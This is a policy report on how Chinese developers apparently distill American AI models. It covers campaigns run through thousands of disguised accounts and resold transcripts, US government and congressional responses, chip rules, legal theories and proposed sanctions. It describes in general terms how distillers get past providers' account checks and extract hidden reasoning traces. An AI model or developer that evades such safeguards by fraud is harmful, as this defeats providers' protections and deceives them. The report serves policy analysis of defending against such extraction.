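Even a check that distillers can evade costs them something, because they have to replace every account the provider closes. The extra cost of a campaign is roughly:

extra cost = c × E / n

Here E is the number of exchanges, n is the number an account completes before the provider closes it, and c is the added cost of getting each new account past the check. Anthropic said Alibaba's spring campaign made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, or about 1,150 per account. If an identity check had added a hypothetical $50 per account, the campaign would have cost $1.25 million more, or about 4 cents per exchange, which Alibaba could easily afford.

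If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would have needed 288,000 accounts and cost $14.4 million more. Suppliers might also have struggled to find that many people willing to pass the identity check. Identity checks therefore work much better when the provider also detects distillation quickly. But they don't raise the cost of buying transcripts of conversations that honest users have already had.

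The ownership ban also excludes customers who have no intention of distilling a model, such as a Chinese company's European subsidiary that only wants help with its accounts. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the ban could affect hundreds of millions in revenue. The ban may also help Anthropic's rivals. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bans Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that the absence of American products in China spurred the growth of domestic models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

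A complete ban on foreign access would be far more effective than restricting Chinese-controlled companies, but also far more harmful. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them at the end of June 2026. Uren thinks those controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models. He expects resellers to adapt to any weaker restriction.

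### What Washington has done

In NSTM-4, a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. He also promised to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but announced no penalties. According to Axios, he wrote that foreign developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

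The State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the promised steps were reasonable but too weak to stop companies so committed to catching up. He was most disappointed that the memorandum didn't mention tighter controls on chips, and suggested the White House may have wanted to protect an upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from an American think tank, also called for chip measures and specific ways to hold distillers accountable.

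A separate presidential order, NSPM-11, directs defense and intelligence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting models from copying. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the order is also meant to ensure that no vendor can cut off the American military's AI. Distillation could give a foreign army the same independence from vendors.

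In early April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Antitrust law limits this kind of cooperation between competitors. In 2014, US antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical details of cyber threats, such as the network addresses that attackers use. Agreeing to refuse the same customer would be riskier, because a court could treat that as a boycott. The risk would be greatest if the customer turned out to be an honest reseller that had been undercutting the three companies' prices. The companies can reduce the risk by sharing only evidence and deciding separately whom to ban.

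Several bills in Congress address distillation or the Chinese models that may result from it. The table gives their status as of the latest reports, from October and November 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Require assessments of distillation campaigns, list those responsible and authorize sanctions | A House committee approved it on April 22; not law in mid-November |
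| Bipartisan bill on federal guidance | Have NIST, the US standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation | Sponsors announced it in October |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Sponsors introduced it on October 1 |
| Senate version of the 2027 defense bill, section 1651 | Bar the Defense Department from using models from named Chinese companies | A Senate committee approved it; not law in mid-October |

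Only the first bill would punish distillers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* outlines its provisions. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. A sponsor of the second bill says it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

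The defense bill is more likely to become law in some form, because Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version the full House passed with the Senate committee's. The two chambers still have to agree on a text, so the section on Chinese models could change or disappear.

That section also covers "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from a banned model by fine-tuning, distillation or other means. This could affect American companies such as Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and says about a quarter of the computing power went into that base. Officials would have to decide whether that makes Composer 2 "substantially derived" from Kimi. The decision would be even harder if a company had trained only on Kimi's answers,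 because tests of a model's origin rarely detect that kind of copying.

### Blacklists and chips

The Commerce Department's Entity List requires American exporters to get a license before supplying a listed company. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Zhou found that the department still hadn't listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October. A month later, Hansen was still calling for such listings.

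Zhipu's experience suggests that such a listing wouldn't stop distillation by itself. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military through AI, and Anthropic's terms also exclude the company. Yet Anthropic attributes to Zhipu millions of exchanges with Claude through disguised accounts in June and July 2026. The listing was meant to restrict Zhipu's access to American technology such as chips, and it may have slowed the company in that way.

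The Commerce Department took a stronger step with a rule that took effect on November 19. Chinese developers had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centers, which let them use the chips without importing them. Operators now need a license for advanced chips if their data centers provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Like Anthropic's ban, the rule is based on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

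The rule doesn't mention copying as an offense, but it could affect distillers more than the bans do. A data center that runs thousands of processors for one customer is much harder to hide than an API account. Sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers as facing both the government's new rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation. The two pressures reinforce each other because a developer that gets fewer reasoning traces needs more computing power to develop the same abilities through reinforcement learning.

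### Which laws could apply

No court has clearly decided whether distilling a competitor's model is illegal. The answer may depend on how the developer got the text.

Contract law applies most simply when a developer opens its own account, because anyone who does so agrees to the provider's terms, which forbid training a competing model. The provider still has to prove who was behind a false name, estimate its losses and collect damages from a company whose assets may be in China. A developer that buys transcripts usually hasn't agreed to those terms, so the provider may have a contract claim only against the reseller.

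Copyright gives a provider only a weak claim against a distiller. American law requires a human author, so a provider probably has no copyright in text that its model generated. Providers also commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Even if the text were protected, copyright would cover its wording and not the ability to solve equations, which is what the distiller wants.

A trade secret claim would be strongest for hidden reasoning. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the accused must have obtained it by improper means. Providers sell ordinary answers to millions of people, so those answers are hard to call secret. But providers encrypt reasoning traces, and a distiller that lies about its identity to extract them may be using improper means. The distiller could argue that it was reverse engineering a product it could buy,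 which the law allows. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. Just Security suggests it may fit better than trade secret law, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. The clearest case is the use of a stolen API key. A customer who opens an account honestly and then breaks the rule against training is harder to prosecute, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people don't violate this law by misusing information they are entitled to access. Someone who only buys transcripts hasn't accessed the provider's computers.

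Prosecutors would also struggle to bring defendants from China to an American court. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has proposed that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distill a model in violation of its terms of service. That would close some of the gaps, but it would let companies decide through those terms what counts as a crime. Depending on the wording, it could also cover American academics who train small research models on ChatGPT's answers.

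### The case for sanctions

Just Security argues that distillation will continue as long as it offers a "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". Closing accounts doesn't change that, since distillers replace them within hours. The article proposes increasing pressure on the companies in stages and giving them a way to end it at each stage, such as a verifiable commitment to stop distilling.

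The government would begin by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. To list a company, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company acts against US national security or foreign policy interests. But listed companies have evaded restrictions by creating new subsidiaries within weeks. A rule that would extend listings to companies at least half owned by a listed one was suspended until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

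The president would then declare a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities. This would let the government stop American cloud companies from renting computing power to the listed developers for training, and freeze the assets of individual researchers and proxy resellers. If the developers still didn't change their behavior, the government would, as a last step, freeze their own assets and bar Americans from doing business with them. Foreign data centers that kept serving them could face the same penalties.

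Unlike criminal charges, the plan's sanctions wouldn't require an arrest and could target the resellers on whom many distillers depend. But the government would need evidence about each company, and the errors in its September advisory cast doubt on whether it would name the right models and dates. Sanctions on a whole company would also do little about conversations already sold or copies of its models that people have already downloaded.

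Just Security acknowledges that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself. Uren thinks the administration held back because of this kind of trade dispute. He considers action against specific companies more promising than other measures, but doubts that Washington has enough leverage to change the Chinese AI industry. He wrote that in July, before Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their protections and before the rule on rented chips. If Zhipu's delay is confirmed, American measures will have had more effect than he expected, although not through the sanctions Just Security recommends.

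### Double standards and countermeasures

China's Commerce Ministry responded in July to reports that US officials were considering sanctions. It accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and threatened "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry also pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Sanctions would hurt those companies too, which gives Beijing some support within the United States.

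Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the United States applies a double standard. It cites Alpaca and Vicuna, which American universities trained on GPT's answers, and presents Anysphere's Composer 2 as proof that American companies also distill Chinese models. The university examples support the paper's point that distillation is normal. Composer 2 is a poor comparison, because Anysphere started from weights that Moonshot had published for others to use and didn't need thousands of false accounts.

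According to the Fudan analysis, distillation can't replace deeper innovation. But the analysis also predicts that US restrictions will raise training costs and create a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, and that in the longer term they will push Chinese developers to innovate faster. Both effects are possible. Higher costs and scarcer data would mean that access to American models had helped Chinese developers considerably.

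The strongest complaint about double standards concerns the American companies' own training data. Authors sued Anthropic, alleging that it had downloaded about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025, a federal court in California ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies proceed. Anthropic then agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion. After the company accused Chinese labs of distillation in February 2026, Elon Musk mocked it, saying it was objecting to the theft of what it had itself taken from human programmers. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) also describes questions about who owns the data in AI systems as "fraught".

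Just Security replies that distillers used deliberate fraud, that their models could reach the Chinese military, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. The fraud argument is the weakest, because downloading pirated books is deliberate too. The court argument is stronger. Authors won a very large settlement from Anthropic, which has little prospect of collecting damages from a company in China. But the fair-use ruling could also help distillers. If AI companies may train on books without permission, they will find it harder to argue that copyright forbids others from training on a chatbot's answers.

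China could also change its own law. If it adopted the compulsory licenses that Han Shuo proposes, an American company that sued a licensed distiller in a Chinese court could probably win no more than the set license fee. American sanctions would still apply.
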